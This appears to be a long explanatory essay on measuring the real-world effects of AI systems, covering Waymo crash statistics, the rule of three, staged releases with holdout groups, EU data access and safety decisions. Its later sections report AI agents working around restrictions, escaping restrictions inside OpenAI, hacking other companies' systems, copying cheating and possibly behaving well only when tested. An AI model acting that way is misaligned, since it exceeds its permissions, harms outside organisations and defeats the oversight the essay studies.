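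Researchers retracted a safety analysis of Waymo's robotaxis, citing discrepancies in New York City's data. *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) reports that the revised version found Waymo's cars had 62% fewer injury crashes than for-hire vehicles and 87% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The revised version still compares Waymo's driving in other cities with taxis in New York, where Waymo has tested only eight cars, each with a person at the wheel.

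### From risk per mile to the effect on a city

A lower risk per mile reduces a city's crashes only if robotaxis replace enough human driving. Suppose robotaxis drive 100 million miles and injury crash rates match those in the IIHS study: 0.28 per million miles for robotaxis and 1.49 for human drivers.

| Human miles replaced | Crashes avoided | Crashes involving robotaxis | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
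| 100 million | 149 | 28 | −121 |
| 50 million | 75 | 28 | −47 |
| 19 million | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 28 | +28 |

The last row applies if all the passengers would otherwise have taken the train, walked or stayed at home. In that case robotaxis replace no driving, so any driving they do adds crashes. With 82% fewer crashes per mile, robotaxis that do replace driving would increase crashes only if they drove more than five times the miles they replaced. Waymo is therefore wrong to argue that its service could increase crashes only by raising total driving by more than 80%.

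Robotaxis also drive between passengers. Streetsblog (2026), which shares a parent company with Open Plans, reports that Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for Uber and Lyft in New York. Replacing those services trip for trip would increase driving by about 15% (1.71 ÷ 1.49). New York's lack of parking could raise that figure, and shorter distances between passengers could lower it. The extra driving matters for congestion but much less for safety, because with 62% fewer injury crashes per mile, there would still be about 56% fewer per passenger mile. What people would have done without a robotaxi is much more uncertain.

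City totals can't settle whether Waymo's cars reduce traffic injuries. Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. It calls this a 2.6% increase, but 11 more injuries is an increase of 0.4%. Chance alone could easily change the total by 150 in either direction from one such year to another.

Waymo drove about 35 million more miles in the area in 2025 than in 2023. If all of those miles replaced human driving, they would have prevented about 34 reported injury crashes based on the IIHS rates, or about 136 based on Waymo's benchmark without its correction for unreported crashes. Either reduction could be real but too small to see in the total. The article also notes that pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. Waymo accounted for less than 0.03% of the miles driven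 on ordinary roads there in 2023, so it can't have had much to do with the rise.

A better test would compare cities that got robotaxis at different dates, using estimators designed for staggered rollouts. No such study seems to exist yet. The nearest precedent is *The Cost of Convenience*, which links the arrival of ride-hailing services such as Uber to more driving, more delays and additional deaths valued at $5.3 to $13.2 billion a year. The effects were larger in cities where more people had used public transport or shared cars. Robotaxis may also draw passengers from these, but they drive more safely, so the finding on deaths may not apply to them.

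Waymo's effect on crashes is still too small for a citywide study to detect. Its cars accounted for roughly 0.4% of driving on ordinary roads in the San Francisco area in 2025, so even if they prevented 81% of injury crashes on those miles, the regional total would fall by only 0.3%. Comparing small areas inside and just outside the service zone would work better because the share of robotaxis differs more between them, though cars that cross the boundary would make the comparison less clear.

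### The rule of three

Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied. To find out how reassuring that is, suppose each mile carries the same small risk p, independently of the others. The probability of no deaths in n miles is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If no events occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the risk per trial, p, is the value at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no events. That chance is about e^(−np), and setting it to 0.05 gives np = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3. The upper bound is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

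If a fleet drives 50 million miles without a fatal crash, the upper bound on its rate is 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. A fleet with that rate would have no fatal crashes over 50 million miles about a third of the time.

American traffic killed 1.26 people per 100 million miles in 2023. Showing a lower rate would take about 240 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.26 × 100 million). If the rate fell to 1.1, it would take about 270 million, so the standard gets harder to meet as human driving improves. The requirement also depends on how the human rate is measured. Against the rate of 2.2 fatal crashes above, it is only about 136 million miles, because that rate counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out freeways.

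Waymo has now driven more than 240 million miles. City Journal counts two fatal crashes in 220 million miles, and neither victim was riding in the Waymo. With two events, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 6.3, so the upper bound on the fatal crash rate is 2.9 per 100 million miles, still above the human rate of 2.2. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries. The evidence on deaths is encouraging, but Waymo itself says it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion.

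### AI agents that misbehave

AI agents have no equivalent of a car's odometer to measure how much they are used. Public incident databases collect mostly news stories, so they depend on what journalists find interesting and can contain several entries for one event. Companies' own disclosures are more detailed. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Also in October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

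Nineteen cases in a million tasks would be a much higher risk than 19 in a billion. The ideal denominator is probably narrower than all tasks, because an agent can only work around a restriction if it meets one. The cluster in May and June is also hard to interpret, because agents may have behaved worse then, or the companies may not yet have found and published the later cases.

Detection is the equivalent of reporting a crash to the police, and it can change quickly. In this invented example, agents become safer while the number of known incidents quadruples:

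| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 10 | 5 |
| Incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Share that the company detects | 10% | 40% |
| Known incidents | 10 | 40 |

A company could avoid this problem by using the same method to check a random sample of tasks from both quarters, including old logs it had never examined.

The rule of three applies to agents too. If an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without an incident, its risk could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 1,000 incidents a day at a million tasks a day. If monitoring catches only half of all incidents, that upper bound doubles to one in 500. The rule also assumes independent trials drawn from the same conditions as real use. Three thousand variations on one task provide much less evidence than 3,000 different tasks. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheating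 from one another, so a single bad example could produce many incidents at once.

### Releases and safeguards as treatments

With a proper denominator, researchers could use the date of a model release or a new safeguard as a treatment. Suppose a company moves some customers to a new model in March and the rest in June. Researchers could compare the change in incidents per million tasks between the two groups from March to May, if the company monitors both in the same way. They would also need to check whether customers give the new model harder tasks or wider permissions. If customers do this because the model is more capable, the extra incidents are part of the effect of releasing it, but they don't show that it behaves worse on the same task.

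Safeguards are harder to evaluate because companies tend to introduce them after a month with unusually many incidents. If the number was high by chance, it would probably fall the next month even without the safeguard. Some effects also follow directly from what the safeguard does. After the October cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which was bound to reduce unintended actions on outside websites during those tests. A drop in those incidents wouldn't show whether Claude had become less likely to work around other restrictions.

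Small numbers of incidents limit both designs. If incidents fall from 20 to 10 over the same number of tasks, the drop is not statistically significant at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.10), even before allowing for change in a comparison group. Researchers can gain precision by counting less serious events, such as blocked attempts to exceed permissions, but only if these rise and fall with the serious ones.

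Effects on cyberattacks are hard to measure partly because attackers adapt. A safeguard on one model may lead attackers to switch to another, so incidents involving the first model can fall while total attacks stay the same. Victims often don't know whether an attacker used AI, let alone which model, which makes exposure hard to measure. Researchers could instead compare types of attack that a new model makes much easier with types that it barely affects, before and after its release. But if defenders use the model to find old flaws and past break-ins, the number of known security incidents will rise after the release even if attackers never use it. Dating each break-in by when it began rather than when it was discovered would remove part of this error, though recent months would look safer than they were because some break-ins would still be undiscovered.

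## Planning a release so that its effects can be measured

For 26 weeks in 2023, the petition website Change.org ran an A/B test of its AI writing tool. In an A/B test, a company usually gives a feature to randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) could not use the 82,504 petitions from those weeks in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, because they did not know which users had the tool, or even how many. They relied instead on the tool's eleven-week delay in Australia. That left the tool's effect on the share of petitions that got a comment within 30 days uncertain, with a 95% interval from −6.4 to +1.3 percentage points.

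A list of who had the tool during the test would have let researchers compare people with and without it in the same country, although Change.org was still changing the tool's instructions at the time. Keeping such a list takes very little effort if it is planned before the launch.

### What to decide before the launch

Suppose a company is about to launch a chatbot in a country with 100 regions. The company, or a regulator with a say in the launch, would need to do six things:

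1. **Fix the outcomes and the analysis.** Publish one or two main outcomes, the formula for estimating the effect, and the size of effect that would change a decision.
2. **Draw the order of access by lottery.** In a randomised phase-in, every region gets the chatbot eventually, but chance decides when. Pairing similar regions and tossing a coin within each pair makes the groups more alike.
3. **Keep a holdout group.** Some randomly chosen regions wait until a date that the company announces in advance. Once they have the chatbot too, there is no comparison left, so a six-month holdout cannot measure an effect on hiring that takes two years to appear.
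4. **Record exposure.** Log when each region got access, which model it got and how much people used it, including any use in regions that should still be waiting.
5. **Arrange outcome data from outside the company.** Someone who stops using the chatbot after going into hospital disappears from the company's logs.
6. **Set the date of the first reading.** If analysts test the data five times at the 5% level and stop at the first significant result, the risk of a false alarm rises to about 14%. Early safety checks therefore need a stricter threshold.

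### How small an effect the study could detect

A study has 80% power for an effect if it would detect an effect of that size four times out of five. With the usual 5% test, the smallest such effect is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the power). If 50 of the 100 regions get the chatbot, and the change in the outcome varies between regions with a standard deviation of 5%, then:

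standard error = 5% × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 1%

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × 1% = 2.8%

| Regions with access | Regions without | Standard deviation | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 5% | 2.8% |
| 50 | 50 | 3.5%, after pairing similar regions | 2.0% |
| 90 | 10 | 5% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 5% | at least 6.3% |

These figures assume that regions are weighted equally, that their outcomes vary independently and that nothing spills over between them. They are also effects of having access to the chatbot, rather than of using it. If only a fifth of people use it and nobody else is affected, an average effect of 2.8% means an average effect of 14% on users.

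Rare harms are much harder to detect. Suppose the suicide rate is 14 per 100,000 people a year, and 10 million people have access to a chatbot while another 10 million wait. Without the chatbot, the expected number of suicides in each group is 1,400 a year. If suicides occur independently, the difference between the groups has a standard deviation of √(1,400 + 1,400) ≈ 53 from chance alone. The smallest detectable increase is 2.8 × 53 ≈ 148 deaths, or about 11%.

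If only a tenth of the people with access change their use of AI, all 148 extra deaths have to occur among those one million people, who would otherwise have had 140 deaths. Their risk would have to roughly double for the study to reliably detect the increase. This assumes they started at average risk. If their risk was already twice the average, an increase of about 53% would be enough.

The 11% also leaves out lasting differences between regions. Subtracting each region's suicides in the previous year would remove these differences, but it would also add that year's random variation and raise the smallest detectable increase to about 15%. Subtracting the average of the previous five years instead would lower it to just under 12%. The study could detect a much smaller increase, about 3%, if it measured an outcome ten times as common as suicide, which hospital treatment for self-harm may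 well be.

### Users, organisations or regions

The same formula applies whatever the company randomises. The standard deviations below are invented, but individuals' outcomes do vary more than regional averages.

| Unit | Example | Smallest detectable effect | Spillovers | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20,000 people, standard deviation 50% | 2.0% | Users compete with and influence people who are waiting | Easy for the company, but people can share accounts |
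| Organisations | 2,000 firms, standard deviation 20% | 2.5% | Colleagues are in the same group, but firms still compete | Practical for products that employers buy |
| Regions | 100 regions, standard deviation 5% | 2.8% | Captures most local effects, but not national or online ones | Needs reliable location checks and public acceptance |

Randomising users is the best choice when the effect stays mostly with the user, such as how fast they complete a task, because a company with millions of users can easily add more of them to a study, while the number of regions in a country is fixed. For jobs, where one applicant's gain may be another's loss, it is better to accept less precision and randomise regions, or to vary the share of people with access between regions, as the French job-search experiment did.

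### Who has the data

| Data | Usually held by | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | AI developers, cloud hosts and makers of apps | Each covers only its own product |
| Payrolls | Tax authorities and payroll companies | Little information about tasks |
| Health records | Hospitals, insurers and national registers | Miss people who never seek care |
| Platform data | Search engines, social networks and marketplaces | Miss what people do elsewhere |

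OpenAI develops, hosts and sells ChatGPT, so it has the usage logs. Stein and colleagues point out that the language-learning company Duolingo receives the usage data of people who use GPT-4 through its app, and that models running on private hardware may leave no central logs. They suggest that governments ask companies for usage totals by region and by industry. These totals are the right exposure data for a regional phase-in and contain no conversations, though companies may object that they reveal gaps in the market to competitors.

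Regional studies don't need to link individuals' records either. The company publishes the list of regions and dates, and the statistics office counts jobs or deaths in each region. If the company randomises users, someone has to match accounts to payrolls or health records. One method has four steps:

1. The company and the hospital each replace names and email addresses with codes, using the same secret key. Without a key, anyone with a list of email addresses could work out the codes.
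2. A separate organisation, such as a statistics office, matches the codes.
3. Researchers analyse the matched records on that organisation's computers, without names and without copying the data.
4. The organisation checks that the results don't identify anyone before it releases them.

Estimating an effect of access requires the company to supply only each person's code and group, not what anyone wrote to the chatbot. The company should supply these for everyone in the lottery, including people who never opened the product. Accounts with false names will not match a record, and if people with access are more likely to have a matching record, the lottery no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

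### Access for researchers in the EU

Researchers who don't work with the company may be able to get data through Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives vetted researchers access to non-public data from very large platforms and search engines for studies of "systemic risks" such as harm to elections, minors or mental wellbeing. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lets them ask for the results of A/B tests, and commercial concerns are not automatic grounds for refusal. The national regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment, and companies should not prevent them from combining the data with other sources.

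According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but that the chatbot doesn't always search the web to answer. They argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this is unsettled. A request for data about web searches therefore has a clearer legal basis than one about people who treat ChatGPT as a friend. Article 40 doesn't cover chatbots that haven't been designated, and a study of hiring might not qualify as research on a systemic risk.

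The procedure has been slow to produce data. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports from a conference talk that regulators had approved none by mid-September. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, but the group's announcement describes only a request for data. The regulator has 80 working days, or about four months, to decide whether to pass a request to the company, and can take longer in justified cases. Researchers who want to study a launch should therefore apply well before the holdout ends.

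A separate rule, Article 40(12), covers public data and is open to researchers without a university post. It is less useful for studying chatbots, because most conversations are private. Neither rule requires a company to run an experiment, so researchers can get data on a holdout group through Article 40 only if the company created one.

### Using the randomness in a chatbot's answers

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it often gives different answers to the same message. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, show how to use this randomness to estimate the effect of a feature of the answers, such as friendliness. The company can record another answer the chatbot could have given and how likely it was relative to the one the user saw. Alternatively, it can have the chatbot answer the same message many more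 times and count how often the feature appears.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with distressed users 80% of the time and with other users 20% of the time. Half of the distressed users and a tenth of the others feel worse the next day, whether or not the chatbot agreed with them. With 100 users of each kind, 42% of the users it agreed with feel worse, compared with 18% of the rest, even though agreement has no effect.

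Having the chatbot answer each message many times would reveal the 80% and 20% probabilities. Weighting the answers by these probabilities, as in the emulated trial of AI use and depression, makes both averages 30% and removes the false effect. That trial had to estimate its weights from what people reported about themselves. Here the probabilities come from the chatbot's own answers, so researchers don't need to know who was distressed.

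The method cannot measure effects in cases where the chatbot almost always gives the same kind of answer. If it nearly always agrees with people who have delusions, researchers can learn little from those conversations about what disagreement would do. Athey and colleagues also note that the estimate includes the effects of anything that tends to accompany the feature, so if friendly answers are usually longer, part of the estimated effect may come from length. Because the method compares one answer with another, it cannot measure the effect of having a chatbot at all. Measuring a harm that builds up over months would still require a holdout group.

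### Objections to a staged release

Many releases are already staged, as when Google launched AI Overviews in the United States before other countries. Staging makes some people wait for a system that might help them, but deciding who waits by lottery is no less fair than letting the company choose. The case for a lottery is weaker when there is already good evidence of a large benefit, for instance from a tool that helps doctors detect cancer. The company should then give everyone the tool and randomise only the order in which people receive later changes.

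The people who get access first may be harmed, and most will not have agreed to take part in a study, but an ordinary release exposes more people to the same risk. In the suicide example, an 11% increase means about 148 extra deaths in the year among the 10 million people with access. Releasing the chatbot to all 20 million would cause about 296, and there would be no comparison group with which to detect them. This is a good argument for delaying some people's access, but it does not replace consent to the use of their health records. An independent ethics board should review the plan and set a level of harm at which the release stops. Companies shouldn't randomise a feature they already suspect is dangerous just to measure the damage.

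Delaying the release in some regions costs money, and rivals may use the time to win customers. Holding back 10 regions instead of 50 greatly reduces that cost, but raises the smallest detectable effect from 2.8% to 4.7%. Large technology companies already run thousands of experiments a year, according to Athey and colleagues, so they are familiar with the lottery. They have less commercial reason to measure hospital admissions or jobs at other firms, so a regulator may have to require these measurements. Applying the same lottery to every company's new chatbot would stop rivals from winning customers in the waiting regions.

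Without such a rule, people in those regions will use other chatbots. If 60% of people with access use a chatbot and 30% of the holdout group use a similar one, the lottery changes the behaviour of only 30% of people. The smallest detectable effect on those people is then 2.8 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 9%, instead of the 2.8 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 5% it would be if nobody in the holdout group used one. The estimate is still useful because it measures what this product adds to the chatbots already available.

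The company may also replace the model before the first results arrive. It can plan for this by defining the treatment from the start as access to the service, including its updates, and estimating the effect of that access. To find out what a new model changes, it can keep a random group of users on the old one for a few months. This second holdout withholds only an upgrade, so users give up less and it is easier to justify, but it cannot detect a harm that both models share.

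## Using the results in decisions about AI safety

An estimate good enough for one decision can be useless for another. A company deciding this week whether to offer a chatbot in ten more regions can't wait for two years of payroll data. A court can wait that long, but it needs to know what happened to one particular person.

| Decision | Estimate needed | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Widen a staged release | The largest harm from access that the data cannot rule out | Before the next stage, often within weeks |
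| Reverse a release | The effect of taking the system away from people who rely on it | Days |
| Keep or change a safeguard | The safeguard's effect on total harm, including harm that moves to rival products | Weeks to months |
| Trust the next risk forecast | How often earlier forecasts came true | Months |
| Assign liability | The probability that the system caused one person's harm | Years |
| Set labour policy | The effect on total employment, and who loses | Years, with regular updates |

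### Widening or reversing a release

Suppose a company has decided to stop a release if its chatbot raises hospital visits for self-harm by more than 5%. After the first stage of the release, the estimated effect is +1%, with a 95% interval from −6% to +8%. The increase is not statistically significant, but the interval includes increases above 5%, so the company doesn't yet have good grounds to widen the release. If companies could widen a release whenever they found no significant harm, they would have a reason to run small, noisy studies, which rarely produce significant results.

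The effect of gaining access to a system is also a poor guide to the effect of losing it. When companies withdrew or changed AI companions, signs of anxiety in users' posts increased, regardless of how the companions had affected those users before. A company that finds its system harmful could close it to new users at once and withdraw it from existing users gradually. It would then have to measure the effects on the two groups separately.

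### Judging whether a safeguard works

A safeguard has its own release date, so researchers can study it as a treatment. New American laws on chatbots may let them compare states. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, reports that New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's at the start of 2026, and that Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws. California's law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI and to remind young users every three hours to take a break. The psychiatrist Eric Lin, who testified for Washington's law, told Mills Rodrigo that the law would give people a chance to learn whether such measures work, but that companies should share more data.

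The laws' different dates help only if the chatbots differed between states. If a company shows the reminder to every American teenager because that is easier, there is no state without it to compare against. The laws also combine several measures, so a comparison of states would measure their combined effect. A company could learn more about the reminders by introducing them for a random half of its young users in states that don't require them.

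Researchers also need to know when a safeguard was working. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that filters dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap at the time. A study that treated the safeguard as active from its announcement onward would count some unfiltered use as filtered, and would probably understate how well the filter works.

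### Checking forecasts against outcomes

Developers publish risk assessments around the time of a release, and later events can show how accurate those assessments were. If a company gives each of twenty events a 10% chance and its estimates are accurate, about two should happen. A rating of "low" can't be checked this way because it doesn't specify how many events to expect. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

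Even precise forecasts of catastrophes are hard to check. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99% if the annual risk is 1%, and 90% if the risk is 10%, so one such year favours the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Forecasts of common events are much easier to check, such as how many of a million agent tasks will involve an attempt to get around a restriction. A warning can also lead a company to add a safeguard that prevents the harm, in which case the absence of harm doesn't prove the warning wrong.

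Outcome data can also arrive late. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which the company found in August, and that these contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Anyone who had checked a forecast against the July disclosure would have counted three cases instead of four.

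### Assigning liability

If a system multiplies the risk of some harm by R, then (R − 1) ÷ R of the cases among exposed people would not have happened without it. That is two thirds of cases when R is 3 and half when R is 2. Some American courts have therefore treated a doubling of risk as the point at which a product more likely than not caused a particular person's illness.

Many harms would fall short of that standard. In the earlier example of a chatbot that raised suicides by 11%, R is 1.11 and the share is about 10%. The chatbot would have caused about 148 deaths. No family could show from the statistics alone that it had probably caused their relative's death, but a regulator could act on the total.

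The formula assumes that the chatbot never prevents a suicide. If it prevents some and causes others, R reflects only the net effect, and the formula understates the share of deaths that the chatbot caused. Evidence about the individual can matter more than an average across users. The parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. Records of his conversations are direct evidence about that allegation.

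### Setting labour policy

Governments can usually wait longer for evidence about jobs, but they need to know the total effect. The 19% gap in young Americans' employment is a difference between occupations, so a finance ministry can't use it to calculate how many people will need unemployment benefits.

Many policies don't depend on the cause of job losses. Benefits help a 23-year-old programmer equally whether firms stopped hiring because of AI or high interest rates. The cause matters for policies aimed at AI, such as a tax on its use or a subsidy for firms that adopt it. The studies of software reviews and foreign affiliates are the most relevant here because they estimate how adoption affects hiring, but they don't show what happens to the people those firms didn't hire.

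### Results that arrive after the next model

| Study | Event | Result published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua | Release of Fable 5, June 2026 | 2026 | Under 6 months |
| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | US launch of AI Overviews, May 2024 | Current version October 2026 | About 29 months |
| Cui and colleagues | Cover-letter tool, April 2023 | 2026 | At least 32 months |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, on young workers | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | First version 2025 | More than 2 years |

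Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Fable 5 four months later. At that pace, a company would release about seven generations of models in the 29 months it took to get the current estimate for AI Overviews.

Part of the delay is unavoidable because some effects take years to appear. Hua got a result quickly by choosing an outcome that could be measured within seven days. But researchers also spend months obtaining data and revising papers. Payroll companies have new figures every month, so researchers could produce a first estimate within weeks if they arranged access before the launch.

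Reviews of safety claims can fall behind too. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published in May, points out that the claim covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced by May.

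Whether an old estimate applies to a new model depends on what caused the effect. AI Overviews reduce clicks because they answer questions at the top of the page, and a newer model would presumably reduce them too. The differences between models in Vaid's experiments suggest that effects that depend on a model's behaviour are less likely to apply to a new one.

### Harms without outcome data

Researchers have no outcomes to compare for a catastrophe that has never happened. They can study near misses, but these are informative only if they have the same causes as the catastrophe. Even for ordinary harms, years without an incident may rule out only fairly high risks, as the rule of three shows. Other harms may build up so slowly that they become visible only after everyone has the system.

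Models that a company uses only internally have no public rollout. This is a serious gap, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from outside use of its models than from internal use. A company could introduce a model to its own teams on different dates and compare incidents. But the teams share code, and there may be too few of them to detect anything but a large effect.

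Outsiders have begun to examine internal use in other ways. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part voluntarily. This pilot assessment covered one month.

### What a safety claim rests on instead

Anthropic's August report shows how a company argues that a model is safe when there is little outcome data. One part concerns misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It bases these claims on tests, knowledge of how it trained the models, and experience with earlier models. Only the experience with earlier models resembles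 outcome data, and it helps only if the new models are similar to them.

Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise when they are being tested, which weakens the tests. METR (2026) had already raised this doubt about Opus 4.6 in March. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass and still be dangerous.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A claim of low risk that depends on limited capabilities weakens as models become more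 capable, even if no accident occurs.

The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Experience after release did help with the February claim about automated research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. That evidence included a small survey about how people used the model, in which Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported since the release that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. The lack of reports is evidence only to the extent that someone would have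 noticed and reported a success.

By November, METR had much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the company's models as of 15 July, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

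Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's broader findings on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an OpenAI security incident, argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views. That standard is reasonable, and the assessment falls well short of it, though METR did list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

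### Learning by deployment

AI developers have long argued that releasing systems gradually is a safety measure. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt, and that companies learn best from rapid feedback. It also accepted that the balance of benefits and dangers could shift, and said it would then change its plans for continuous deployment.

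Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a related argument in a reply reproduced in full in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argues that a responsible company can raise standards across the industry, and has far more influence if its models are among the most advanced. He adds that Anthropic has strong safeguards against biological misuse partly because it has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for weapons. A company can learn about such attempts only from real users, which supports the argument for deployment, but deployment also gave those users a model they could try to misuse.

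Critics reply that the lessons may come too late. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents began escaping their restrictions inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI did not disclose this until the end of July, and a METR investigation in August showed that the events were worse than the company had first implied. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superhuman AI would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake.

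The events of 2026 give each side some support. The incidents were small compared with a catastrophe, but they changed companies' behaviour. Cotra writes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. However, the agents escaped during internal work and testing, so the incidents are weak evidence that companies need public releases to learn. They are better evidence that companies should disclose incidents quickly.

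Much of the dispute depends on how fast harm appears compared with how fast access grows. Suppose a chatbot starts with one million users and the number doubles every month. If a harm takes two months to become visible, the chatbot will have four million users by then, and if it takes six months, 64 million. Gradual release works well if the company can detect the harm early and then undo it, but the company cannot undo the release of a model that people have downloaded to their own computers.

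*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI advances quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments may adopt measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

Better measurement can ease this dilemma for common and reversible harms, but it does much less for catastrophes. If a delay does society 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe would do 1,000, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. No study of past releases could distinguish a reduction of 0.05 points from one of 0.5. The decision therefore has to be based on tests, safeguards and judgement, and waiting for an estimate of the effect amounts to deciding against the delay.

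### Legal duties and voluntary commitments

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments continuously track the effects of deployed systems, much as they track inflation. It predicted that without this tracking, harmful deployments would take governments by surprise and lead to hurried and poorly informed laws.

The EU's AI Act requires some monitoring after release. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, but within ten days for a death and two for a widespread incident. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules on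 high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, the two articles will apply to few systems.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026: Global Risks and Governance Implications*.

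These duties don't require a comparison group. Article 73 also applies once a provider has established a causal link between its system and an incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. That standard suits a malfunctioning medical device but not a chatbot that raises hospital admissions by 3%, because nobody could connect any single admission to the chatbot.

American commitments are voluntary. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic, one of the signatories, has since brought in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Auditors can check whether a company follows its safety procedures, but this would not show whether its product has made anyone lonelier or put anyone out of work.

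### Connecting use, incidents and impacts

Stein and colleagues propose that governments link data on which organisations build a model into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Usage data might show, for example, that many employers screen applicants with the same few systems, so that one biased model could shut the same people out of many jobs. Governments could then check hiring records and require a correction.

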